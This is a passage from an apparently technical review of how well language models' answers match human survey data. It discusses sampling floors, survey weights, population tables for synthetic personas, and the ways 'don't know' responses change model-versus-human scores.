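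Pourdavood took the human data from GlobalOpinionQA, so it is unclear whether they are weighted. The data include Denmark, Norway and Iceland, which are not on the World Values Survey's list of countries for wave 7. Their data probably come from the European Values Study, a sister project with many of the same questions. Pourdavood also chose questions whose answers differ most between countries, and acknowledges that the findings apply only to divisive topics.

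A bigger problem is that the study compares one respondent's answers with national averages. An average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone in the country picks that end, so a respondent who picks it will usually fall outside the range of national averages. The published averages also put a lower limit on how many people agreed with Claude. If a country's average is $d$ steps from the end of the scale, a share of at least $1-d$ must have chosen the end, because everyone else is at least one step away.

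| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Closest national average | People there who gave Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 2 | 1.64 | 64% |
| Men make better leaders (1–4) | 4 | 3.69 | at least 69% |
| Parents beating children (1–10) | 1 | 1.23 | at least 77% |
| Death penalty (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 | at least 33% |
| Homosexuality (1–10) | 10 | 9.02 | at least 2% |

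In the first three rows, Claude gave the same answer as most people in at least one country, yet its answer counts as outside the range of national averages. Pourdavood describes such answers as "positions that no human population holds". More accurately, no population is unanimous, while Claude nearly is, having given the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. A fairer test would count how many individual respondents also fall outside the range of national averages on most questions.

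One of the study's broader claims depends on a very small difference. On a combined scale of tolerance and personal autonomy, Claude scored 1.881 and Denmark 1.869. A slightly different Danish sample, or different weights, could put Denmark ahead. The list of the most similar countries is more reliable, because comparing whole distributions instead of averages gave almost the same ranking.

### When even answers look like representation

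Many earlier models had the opposite problem and spread their answers almost evenly. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put 25 questions to 43 models. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a government survey that asks for facts, such as a person's sex or whether she has given birth in the past year. The human reference data covered about 3.2 million people, so its sampling error was negligible.

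The models tended to choose whichever answer had the label A. The researchers removed this effect by asking each question with the options in different orders and averaging the results. They then measured how even the answers were with *normalised entropy*,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_a M(a)\log M(a),$$

which is 1 when all $N$ options are equally likely and 0 when one option gets everything. Models trained only to predict text came out near 1 on every question. They were about as undecided on whether someone had recently given birth as on whether the person was male or female. Models with further training varied more. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

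A model that always splits its answers evenly between the options will seem to represent some groups better than others. On a two-option question, it scores 0.95 against a group that is 55% in favour and 0.60 against one that is 90% in favour, even if it has learned nothing about either group.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models matched a group better the more even its answers were in the data behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, gave the least even answers among the age and marital groups. The low scores for older people are therefore real, but they may be weak evidence of whose writing the models learned from.

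It is less clear that this explains the newer cross-country results. When asked how much they trust their family, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans chose "trust completely". Jian and colleagues found that GLM-4-9B, their most accurate model, predicted about 40% for both. They see this as a pull towards American answers, but a model that spreads its answers too widely would also do worse for Iraq, because Iraqis were nearly unanimous. However, in a separate check they found no systematic link between how varied a country's answers were and how accurately models simulated them. The results may differ because Jian and colleagues told the models whom to answer as, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not.

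If even answers attract high scores, a country with a poor survey might look well represented because careless or invented answers had flattened its results. This is an inference, which neither group of researchers tested. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the interviews contain random answers, spread evenly over the $N$ options. The recorded share for each option becomes

$$R'(a)=(1-\varepsilon)R(a)+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}.$$

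The Wasserstein distance between the country and an evenly split model then shrinks by a factor of exactly $1-\varepsilon$. If true support is 80% and a fifth of the interviews are random, recorded support is 74%. The evenly split model's score rises from 0.70 to 0.76, while a model that matches the true 80% drops from 1 to 0.94 and a model that always says yes drops from 0.80 to 0.74. Bad data could therefore raise the scores of the undecided models of 2023, but would lower the score of a model as consistent as Claude if it sided with the majority.

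A small sample doesn't have the same effect, since chance errors go in both directions. Other faults make answers less even. People who fear the government may all give the approved answer, and an interviewer who invents answers may copy the village's most common ones. Egypt and Myanmar were among the worst matches for DeepSeek-R1. This is only weak evidence that difficult survey conditions don't generally raise scores, since opinion in those countries may differ from the model's answers for other reasons. A direct test would score the same model answers against a national survey before and after removing suspect interviews.

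## Studies that change the survey or the weights and keep the model fixed

Several studies have changed the human data while keeping the model the same. Some switched surveys, and others added weights or used a different population table. When the questions changed along with the survey, it is harder to tell what caused a change in the result.

### How far a perfect model would be from the survey

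Sampling error leaves even a perfect model some distance from the survey, as in the earlier example of a small religious group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) estimated this distance in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They fine-tuned four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American panel to predict the weighted answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and Muslims. They tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions and 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey by NORC at the University of Chicago.

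To estimate the effect of chance, they used a method called the *bootstrap*. From the $n$ real respondents in a group, they drew $n$ people at random, so that some came up several times and others not at all. Each person kept their answers and survey weight. The researchers recalculated the weighted shares, measured their Wasserstein distance from the original shares, and repeated this 1,000 times. For a group $g$ and a set of questions $Q$, the result is

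$$\text{floor}_g=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{r=1}^{1000}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}W\!\left(D_g(q),\,D_g^{(r)}(q)\right),$$

where $D_g(q)$ is the group's reference distribution and $D_g^{(r)}(q)$ is the one from resample $r$. A resample differs from the original sample about as much as the original sample differs from the whole group, so the floor shows roughly how far a perfect model would be from the survey.

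| Answers | Distance on OpinionQA | Distance on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly across the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B after training | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B after training | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sampling noise alone | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The floor varies widely between groups. On OpinionQA it is 0.012 for White Americans, 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims. The Jewish, Hindu and Muslim groups together account for a third of the floor summed over all 22 groups. All these figures are somewhat too low, because the bootstrap treats the weights as fixed and does not account for bias from people who never answered.

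A difference between two models can be meaningful even if it is smaller than 0.031, because both models are compared with the same reference and its error affects both. Suppose that 50% of a group supports a policy but the survey shows 53%. Two models that answer 70% and 72% are truly 0.20 and 0.22 away from the group. Against the survey, their distances are 0.17 and 0.19, so the difference between them is still 0.02. The error can reverse the order when the models lie on different sides of the group's true figure. A model at 41% is truly closer to the group than one at 60%, but the survey puts them 0.12 and 0.07 away.

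Suh and colleagues present the floor as the lowest distance a model could be expected to reach. It does not give a margin of error for the difference between two models. To get that margin, a researcher can calculate both models' distances in every resample and count how often their order changes. The floor is more useful for spotting results that look too good, because a model well below it has probably learned the quirks of the people in the sample.

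The floor also matters for comparisons between groups. After training, Llama-3-70B was 0.157 away from Hindus and 0.084 from White Americans. Simply subtracting each group's floor removes too much, because chance errors add little to the average distance when the model is already far from the group. It would make the model look about equally good for both groups, at 0.078 and 0.072. If the model's errors and the sampling errors both follow a bell curve, the corrected distance is the square root of the squared distance minus the squared floor, or about 0.136 for Hindus and 0.083 for White Americans. By this rough calculation, the model still matches Hindus less well, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

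### From Pew's panel to the General Social Survey

All four trained models were further from the General Social Survey than from OpinionQA. The questions probably explain most of the increase, since the distance for evenly split answers also rose, from 0.178 to 0.208. Llama-2-7B's distance was 60% of the even-split distance on OpinionQA and 58% on the General Social Survey. The raw distances alone would have made the model look worse at predicting the second survey.

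The benefit of training held when the survey changed. Compared with telling the same model which group to answer for, training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey. Testing on both surveys is a useful check because Pew's panel members take many surveys, so some of the people behind the training data probably also answered OpinionQA questions. If the models had only learned the peculiarities of Pew's panel, the benefit should have been smaller on a survey with different respondents.

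The ranking of the models was less stable. Mistral-7B was ahead of Llama-2-13B on OpinionQA and slightly behind it on the General Social Survey. Differences in either the respondents or the questions could have caused this change. Suh and colleagues also do not say whether they weighted the General Social Survey data as they did Pew's.

### The same answers against two samples of Europeans

A cleaner test keeps the questions and the model's answers the same and changes only the human sample. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, could do this because the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey has two parts. One part has probability samples from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, with telephone interviews for people who were not online. The other has opt-in online samples from all 27 EU countries, but the paper uses only those from the same four. Each part has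 about 4,000 respondents in those four countries.

The survey asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. The answers add up to a score from 3 to 9, where 9 is the loneliest. Li and colleagues compared adults aged 18 to 34 with those aged 65 or over, using the survey's weights. A negative gap means the younger group is lonelier. They had three models answer as individual respondents and separately asked them to estimate the distribution of scores. The last two columns below show how far the estimates of one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, were from each human gap.

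| Country | Gap in the probability sample | Gap in the opt-in sample | Terra's error, probability sample | Terra's error, opt-in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | −0.52 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Italy | −0.89 | −1.35 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Poland | −1.10 | −0.84 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | −1.79 | 0.61 | 1.10 |

Terra's estimates for France and Italy almost match the probability sample but differ from the opt-in sample by about half a point. In Poland, the model's estimates are closer to the opt-in sample. Someone with only one of these samples could not have known how much the result depended on the choice of sample.

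Even so, much of the difference between the samples may be due to chance. The two selected age groups had only 90 to 294 people each per country. Going by the published confidence intervals, the 0.48-point difference between the two French gaps has a margin of error of about 0.54. The differences in Italy and Poland are also within their margins. Only Sweden's difference, 0.49 with a margin of about 0.43, is larger than chance would usually produce.

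In Sweden, the older groups' loneliness scores averaged 3.95 in both samples, while the younger group averaged 5.25 in the probability sample and 5.74 in the opt-in sample. Careless respondents could have caused the younger group's difference, since random answers average 6 and Mercer found that many bogus respondents in an American opt-in survey claimed to be young. But young people in the French and Polish opt-in samples were slightly less lonely than those in the probability samples, so careless answers cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues warn against blaming the sampling method alone, because recruitment and interviewing also differed.

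The main conclusion is the same with either reference sample. Younger people were lonelier than older people in all eight human comparisons. When Terra answered as individual Italians and Poles, its answers showed the opposite pattern, with the older group lonelier. Mistral Small 4's answers did the same for France, Italy and Poland.

The choice of human sample changed which way of asking was better in 2 of 12 comparisons, both in France. Terra's answers gave a French gap of −0.23 when it simulated individuals and −0.95 when it estimated the distribution, so the midpoint is −0.59. The probability sample's gap of −1.00 is below the midpoint and therefore closer to the estimation result, while the opt-in sample's gap of −0.52 is just above it and closer to the simulation result. Researchers can use the same check for any single figure, because a new reference changes which of two models or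 methods is closer only if it falls on the other side of their midpoint. The other exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is less certain because some of its simulated older groups had too few usable answers.

Researchers using the loneliness survey may also have to give up probability sampling for wider coverage, since it has opt-in samples from 27 countries but probability samples from only four. The European Social Survey, another regional project, requires strict probability samples in every participating country, and an expert panel approves each design. It is therefore a safer choice than the World Values Survey for comparing European countries, provided its questions cover the right subjects. The World Values Survey is still useful when the comparison has to extend beyond Europe.

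### The same questions in another year or country

Some researchers want to know whether a better prompt works on more than one survey. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to reduce models' tendency to give socially approved answers. They simulated respondents with characteristics drawn from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a major academic survey of voters, and asked them ten of its questions. It often helped to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, sometimes with more neutral wording as well.

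They then repeated the test on eight of the questions with the 2024 survey, using GPT-4.1-mini both times. On seven of the eight, the new wording moved the model's answers in the same direction in both years: closer to the human answers on climate change, racial diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage, and further away on income inequality, gun regulation and health insurance. On the eighth question, about gender roles, it moved them closer in 2020 and made no clear difference in 2024.

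The size of the model's bias was less stable. With the original wording, the model's lean towards the socially approved answer, relative to the human respondents, changed by an average of about 0.05 between 2020 and 2024, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On racial diversity it grew from 0.43 to 0.51. On gun regulation it went from 0.05 to −0.03, changing from a slight lean towards the approved answer to a slight lean away from it. The researchers drew new simulated respondents to match the 2024 sample, so the model's answers may have changed along with the human ones.

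Chapala and colleagues also tried the new wording on ten World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. On a question about the impact of immigration, it moved the model's answers further from Dutch and German answers but closer to British ones, so a researcher with data from only one country would have recommended or rejected the wording depending on the country. On two other questions, about strong leaders and about the environment versus the economy, the new wording brought the model closer to human answers in all three countries. Results that hold in several national samples are more trustworthy, though these three countries are culturally close and the test used only one model.

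### With and without weights

Chapala and colleagues chose not to use survey weights, and they say their results describe the people who took the American survey, not US adults in general. Their simulated respondents come from the same unweighted data, so the human and simulated groups have a similar mix of ages, parties and other characteristics. This is reasonable for testing a prompt but less suitable for measuring how far a model is from the American public. With the original wording, GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the socially approved answer by an average of 0.187 on the nine questions that had one. Weights would have to move the human answers by almost a fifth of the scale to erase that gap, which seems unlikely, but they could easily reverse a gap of 0.05.

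Suchecki and Florès ran their analysis both ways. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 characteristics of each of their 14,000 real respondents, including 21 personal values, and asked the models to answer as that person. They measured how much these characteristics determine the answers using $R^2$, the share of the variation in answers that a statistical formula can predict for people whose data were not used to fit it.

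Without weights, $R^2$ was 0.192 for humans, 0.695 for Gemini and 0.731 for GPT-5-mini. With weights, it was 0.179, 0.692 and 0.730. The models' answers were far more predictable than people's either way, and weighting made the contrast slightly larger, with the ratio of Gemini's $R^2$ to the human $R^2$ rising from 3.6 to 3.9.

Suchecki and Florès give two reasons for preferring the unweighted version. They were studying how people's characteristics relate to their answers, so they did not need a population estimate. They also argue that applying human weights to a model assumes that the model and the human survey have the same representation errors. The second reason seems weaker in their design because each simulated respondent copies a real one. Giving both the same weight therefore corrects the mix of people in both samples, as in Pew's test of digital twins.

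The first reason is stronger. In the invented example from the OpinionQA section, weighting cut the share of graduates from 60% to 40% and overall support from 58% to 52%, but support was still 70% among graduates and 40% among everyone else. The predictability of the answers hardly changes either. If a share $p$ of people are graduates, $a$ and $b$ are the levels of support in the two groups, and $s$ is overall support, then

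$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)^2}{s(1-s)}.$$

This gives 0.089 without weights and 0.087 with them.

The protection has limits. If 90% of the sample were graduates, $R^2$ would fall to 0.037, because there would be too few non-graduates for education to explain much of the variation. Weights also matter if the relationship differs among people the survey under-represents. The human figure fell from 0.192 to 0.179, perhaps because these people, who get large weights, are harder to predict from their characteristics. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes prediction a little harder.

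The weights in this test corrected the mix of people within each country but did not adjust for differences in population between countries. Suchecki and Florès took exactly 500 people from each of 28 countries, so their pooled results do not represent Europe's population, even with the weights. An estimate of the share of Europeans who trust other people would need both corrections, and the small changes in $R^2$ are little evidence that it could do without them.

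### One set of personas, several counts of the population

Weights depend on population figures, and official figures for the same country can differ. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) measured how much such differences matter for a set of one million fictional Koreans that Nvidia released in April 2026. Researchers can use these profiles to tell a model which person to answer as. Song and Hong tested only whether the profiles have the right mix of people and did not look at opinions.

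It divided adults into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. If $p(c)$ is a cell's share of the real population and $q(c)$ its share of the profiles, the *total variation distance* is

$$\text{TVD}=\frac12\sum_c |q(c)-p(c)|.$$

This is the largest possible error in the share of any group made up of these cells. If it is 1.81 percentage points, for example, no combination of ages, sexes and provinces can be over- or under-represented by more than that.

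| Population table | Distance from the profiles (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Census, November 2024, Korean nationals | 0.56 |
| Census, November 2024, including foreign residents | 1.42 |
| Census, November 2025, Korean nationals | 1.39 |

The register counts Koreans at their registered address, even if they live abroad, while the census counts people who live in the country. Korean election pollsters have to use the register, but a study of everyone living in Korea should include foreign residents, about 1.9 million of whom were aged 19 or over in 2024.

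How well the profiles match the population depends on which official table they are compared with. A million people drawn at random from a table would differ from it by about 0.51 points on average, and usually by 0.45 to 0.57. The profiles differ from the 2024 census of Korean nationals by 0.56 points, so they match it about as well as a random draw would. Their distance from the April 2026 register is 3.5 times what chance would produce. Song and Hong do not claim that Nvidia used the 2024 census, and they chose it as the closest of many tables, so 0.56 is the most favorable figure available.

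The share of people aged 70 and over in the profiles is almost exactly right for January 2025 but 1.1 points too low against the April 2026 register, because Korea's population aged in between. Someone who used only the later register might wrongly conclude that a model underrepresents older people. Song and Hong removed most of the effect of the date by raking the profiles to each month's register, which reduced the range of distances over 19 monthly tables from 1.47 points to 0.27.

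For opinion estimates, errors of this size matter much less than the differences between the two loneliness samples. If support for a policy is 30 points higher among people over 70 than among everyone else, underrepresenting them by 1.1 points lowers estimated support by only about 0.3 points. Even the full distance of 1.81 points could change a two-option Wasserstein score by at most 0.018 if the simulated people in each cell answer like the real ones. Song and Hong did not test that condition, which could fail even with a perfect population table.

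## The European Social Survey study: what to do with "don't know"

Weights can correct the mix of people in a survey, but they don't determine how to treat questions that participants leave unanswered. Wightman, Bied and De Bie had to decide this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026), which compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

The human answers come from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Wightman and colleagues chose it partly because so many studies had already used the World Values Survey that models had probably seen its questions and results in training. They selected 47 questions about values and opinions and asked every model each question 20 times in English. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. The researchers prompted the models to answer with a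 whole number on the survey's scale and took each model's most frequent answer as its answer to the question.

They then compared that answer with each person's answer. If the person's answer to a question is the number $x$ and the model's is the number $y$, the score is

$$1-\frac{|x-y|}{K}.$$

The paper's main text defines $K$ as the number of answer options, but an appendix defines it as the range of the scale, so a model at the opposite end of a five-point scale from a person scores either 0.2 or 0. If $K$ is the range, a group's average score on a question equals the Wasserstein score of a model that always gives the same answer.

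Such a model can't score 1 against a divided public, and it does best by choosing the median answer. The scoring helps models that answer near the midpoint, because the midpoint is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708) scored highest, and Wightman and colleagues single out both as tending to answer at the midpoint. They calculated how well a model that always chose the midpoint would match each group, and concluded that midpoint answering does not explain their main findings.

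On average, the models matched educated, well-off and less religious Europeans better than others. The gap between the people most and least comfortable with their household income was 0.0385. Among social characteristics, the gap was widest for religious denomination, at 0.051, with Protestants matched best and Muslims worst. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the best and worst matched countries, was 0.0896. When the researchers reweighted every country to have the same social mix, the differences between countries hardly changed.

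They applied the survey's weights within countries but not its population-size weights, because they did not want large countries to drive the results. Italy, with 2,865 respondents, therefore counts about four times as much in the overall average as Cyprus, with 685.

### Eight questions that left the score

The respondents left few questions unanswered. The median respondent answered all 47, and the average was 45.4, so about 3.4% of the answers were missing. The questions most often left unanswered asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from left to right (14.9% gave no answer) and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment in the workplace (13.2%). Every other question had a rate below 10%. Wightman and colleagues considered these rates low enough that they made no correction.

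The main results exclude both questions. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered, and for each of these two, at least one model refused in all 20 attempts. This rule removed eight of 53 questions. (The total is 53 instead of 47 because the survey asked three climate questions in three versions each.) Four of the eight were also among the questions that people had most often left unanswered.

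Removing the awkward questions lowered the scores of nine of the ten models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | All questions it answered | Questions every model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.607 | 0.581 |

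Mistral Medium 3.5 answered all 53 questions at least once, so its score on the eight removed questions can be calculated from its scores with and without them. It must have averaged between about 0.75 and 0.8 on those eight, compared with 0.584 on the rest. The left-right scale may be one reason, since many people place themselves near the centre and a model that did the same would be close to most of them. Removing the eight questions also moved GPT-5.2 ahead of Mistral Medium 3.5 in the ranking.

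Both columns have drawbacks. The first compares models on different questions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answers to only 46 of the 53. The second compares models fairly but leaves out where people stand between left and right, a large omission for a study of values. A researcher who reports only the second should list the omitted questions, as Wightman and colleagues do.

They conclude that a model's exact score means little but that the gaps between social groups are stable. To test this, they resampled both the people and the models' answers 5,000 times. Some rounds had as few as 41 questions, yet the gaps between groups barely changed. DeepSeek V4's score had a 95% interval of 0.594 to 0.650, compared with 0.608 to 0.609 when they resampled only the people. The test is reassuring about the 45 questions that remained, but it never included the eight excluded questions, so it can't show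 whether the gap between men and women, for instance, would be the same with the harassment question included.

Missing answers to the remaining questions probably matter less. If they would have scored 0.2 lower than the recorded ones, including them would lower the average by only about $0.034\times0.2=0.007$, which is far too little to explain the income gap. But the gap between women and men is only 0.0095, so a difference between women and men in skipping questions could account for a good part of it.

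The background questions had many more missing answers. Wightman and colleagues report that 20.8% of respondents did not state their income, so the results by income group describe only the people who did. But only 1.4% did not say how comfortable they were with their household income, and the results grouped by that question show the same pattern.

### Why people give no answer

Someone who leaves the left-right question blank may have no political views, or may be left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration. Others may not know what "left" means in politics, or may prefer not to tell a stranger. The European Social Survey records refusals separately from "don't know", but this identifies only the people who openly decline, because others can avoid the question by saying "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, cite Berinsky's finding that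 people answered "don't know" on racial integration to avoid giving a socially unacceptable opinion. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* adds that the points on the scale may be unclear, or that people may not want to make the effort.

Survey researchers have argued most about whether people answer "don't know" to avoid effort. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose a no-opinion option. In their view, such an option lets people with real opinions avoid the work of forming an answer. Many survey organisations followed their advice and stopped offering the option.

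Elkjær and Wlezien tested that advice online in 2022 with 4,810 Americans from Prolific. Everyone answered the same eight questions about policies such as the minimum wage, but only half saw a "don't know" option. The other half could skip any question but did so only 10 times out of 19,240. People who saw the option gave no opinion 15% of the time. Their rate was about 6% to 13% on most issues, 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the federal estate tax.

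Respondents who were offered "don't know" but still gave an answer felt surer of it than people who never saw the option, especially about the estate tax. If the extra "don't knows" had come from people avoiding effort, they should have felt no surer. One respondent wrote to the researchers that an answer given without the option was "forced and therefore invalid". The results suggest that many people who say "don't know" really don't know, at least on obscure subjects.

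The "don't know" option hardly changed the balance between support and opposition in the public as a whole. Among people who took a side, the average shift over the eight issues was about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The option mattered more for people who knew little about politics. Without it, they divided almost evenly on keeping the estate tax, as they would if many were guessing. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. But on three of the eight issues, Elkjær and Wlezien did not find the shift they had expected in this group.

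In a model study, the survey's format can therefore create part of the gap between social groups. Guesses, like the random answers in the World Values Survey example, make a group's reference distribution more even, which favors models that spread their answers evenly.

### On the screen, read aloud or kept from view

The 14.9% on the left-right scale came from people who were not offered "don't know". In the European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2024), "(Refusal)" and "(Don't know)" appear in brackets beside their codes. The European Social Survey's *ESS9 source questionnaires* (2023) allow interviewers to record such an answer if someone gives it, but not to read it out, offer it or include it on the card that respondents see. Wightman and colleagues' prompt did not offer the option either, so the models and the people faced similar choices.

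Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows how the practice can vary within one questionnaire. On some questions, online respondents see a "Not sure" option, and telephone interviewers read out "Or are you not sure?" On others, online respondents see no such option, and interviewers record "don't know" only if the person volunteers it. Pew combines these volunteered answers with refusals and questions left blank online, and publishes them all as "No answer".

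The share of people who answer "don't know" depends heavily on whether the survey offers that option. Pew Research Center found that 13% of adults chose "Not sure" when asked how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. Across the six opinion questions about AI's effects, pace and regulation that offered the option, the share choosing it ranged from 6% to 19%. Pew did not offer it when asking chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt their creativity, happiness and three other parts of their lives, and at most 1% gave no answer. On happiness, 74% chose "neither helps nor hurts". Some of them may not have known, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

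Experiments on other subjects support this suspicion. Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and gave half of them the option to say they had never heard of him. Among those without the option, 34% said they had some confidence and 42% not too much. These shares were 14 and 17 points lower in the group that had it, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all were about the same. In Australia, the share who rated Chinese universities as average fell from 47% to 33% when people could answer "Not sure".

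Removing the "never heard" answers afterwards does not restore the distribution from the version without that option. Without the option, about 24% of Americans gave one of the two strong answers about Modi or skipped the question. With the option, that share was still about 24% of everyone, but about 35% of those who had heard of Modi. A model could therefore score differently against two versions of the same question even if the researcher dropped every "don't know".

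In both countries, women, people without a degree and the youngest respondents were the most likely to choose the option. Offering it rarely changed how countries compared, and Pew was inclined to include it in future online surveys abroad. Anyone who combines those surveys with older ones, as GlobalOpinionQA did with earlier data, should check which format each used before interpreting a change over time.

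Interviewers can also affect how often people answer "don't know". *'Don't Know' Responses to Survey Items on Trust in Police* found that "don't know" rates in the 2010 European Social Survey differed widely between interviewers and between countries, and that respondents' demographics did not explain these differences. A high rate in one country may therefore reflect how interviewers worked more than how many people lacked an opinion. Pressing people for an answer lowers the rate, but *The effect of probing "don't know" responses on measurement quality* warns that it can make the recorded answers less accurate.

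### One question, four treatments

Suppose 40 of 100 people agree with a statement, 30 disagree and 30 answer "don't know". Model A agrees 60% of the time and disagrees 40%. Model B agrees 30% of the time, disagrees 40% and answers "don't know" 30%. The table shows how closely each model matches the human answers under different ways of handling "don't know".

| Treatment | People | Measure | Model A | Model B |
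|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and rescale | 57 agree, 43 disagree | Jensen-Shannon | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Drop and rescale | 57 agree, 43 disagree | Wasserstein | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Keep as a category | 40 agree, 30 disagree, 30 don't know | Jensen-Shannon | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Place at the midpoint | 40 agree, 30 in the middle, 30 disagree | Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Impute from education | 48 agree, 52 disagree | Wasserstein | 0.88 | 0.95 |

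Model A matches the survey more closely if the researcher drops the "don't knows". Otherwise Model B does, even though it leans towards disagreeing and most people with an opinion agree. The result in the last row depends on an assumption about education, explained below, and on dropping Model B's own "don't knows".

#### Dropping the answers

Dropping "don't know" answers suits a study of which side a model takes, because the comparison then covers only people who took a side. It is also the easiest way to compare people with a model that always answers. Chapala and colleagues dropped non-substantive answers question by question, which removed between 0.3% and 13.7% of the human answers but kept each person's other answers. In the European study, the median shows only that at least half the respondents answered every question, so deleting everyone with a gap could have removed up to half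 the sample.

But dropping the "don't know" answers changes the target population from all adults to adults with an opinion, and the two can differ in education. Suppose that half of the 100 people are graduates. Only 5 of the 50 graduates don't know, and 36 of the other 45 agree. Among the 50 non-graduates, 25 don't know, and only 4 of the other 25 agree. After dropping, graduates make up 45 of the 70 people left, and agreement is 57%. Weighting the two groups equally again would give $0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.16=48\%$. The survey's weights do not prevent this, because the survey organisation calculates them for everyone who took part, not for those who answered a particular question. A researcher who has the respondents' data can recalculate the weights among the people who answered.

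#### Keeping a category for them

When researchers want to know whether simulated respondents can replace real ones, the simulation should reproduce "don't know" answers too. Pew's digital twins, for instance, were "not sure" much less often than the people they copied, and dropping those answers would have hidden this failure. The share of "don't knows" is also related to how confident the other respondents are. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) studied 161 survey questions and found that this share explained about half the variation in those respondents' confidence.

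But a single score that includes the category mixes the opinion with the willingness to give one. Suppose a model matches the people with opinions perfectly and never says "don't know". If a share $d$ of the people don't know, its Jensen-Shannon score is

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\left[d+(1-d)\log_2(1-d)-(2-d)\log_2\!\left(1-\tfrac d2\right)\right]}.$$

This is 0.93 when 1% don't know, 0.72 when 15% don't know and 0.59 when 30% don't know. Model A's score of 0.59 therefore has almost nothing to do with its opinions, since a perfect match among people with opinions would round to the same figure. It is clearer to report the difference in "don't know" rates separately from the match among people who took a position. Both comparisons also require that the model had the same options as the people, because a model that never saw "don't know" should not lose points for not choosing it.

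#### Placing them in the middle

Treating "don't know" as the midpoint keeps everyone in the calculation and lets the researcher use the Wasserstein score, which requires ordered answers. This would make sense if people who don't know were neutral, and some respondents treat the two answers as interchangeable. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked people in Britain about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food, then asked everyone who had chosen "neither/nor" what they had meant. Between 69% and 84% had no opinion, and only 13% to 26% held a middle view.

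People who claimed more interest in politics or science were more likely to hide a lack of opinion in this way, probably to save face. In a later test, printing "don't know" on the card did not reduce the number who chose the middle option. Sturgis and colleagues picked obscure subjects on purpose, so the proportions should be lower for familiar ones.

This is a strong argument against the midpoint treatment, which adds more people without opinions to a category that may already contain many. The treatment also favors models that often choose the middle. A third model that always answered "neither" would score 0.65 against the 40, 30 and 30 people in the example, but only 0.50 if the 30 people who don't know were left out and the midpoint stayed on the scale. The midpoint treatment is best used as a check on whether a conclusion depends on the people who gave no opinion.

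#### Filling in a likely answer

*Imputation* replaces a missing answer with an estimate based on the person's other characteristics. In one common method, the researcher predicts the missing answer, then copies the answer of one of the respondents who did answer and had similar predictions. Repeating this produces several complete datasets, and the differences between them show how uncertain the filled-in answers are. The last row of the table shows a simple version, which assumes that graduates who don't know would agree as often as other graduates, and likewise for non-graduates. It gives the same 48% as recalculating the weights.

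Imputation estimates what the public would say if everyone took a position. That makes sense for people who are being cautious or did not understand the question, but little sense for someone who has never heard of Modi, because that person has no opinion to recover.

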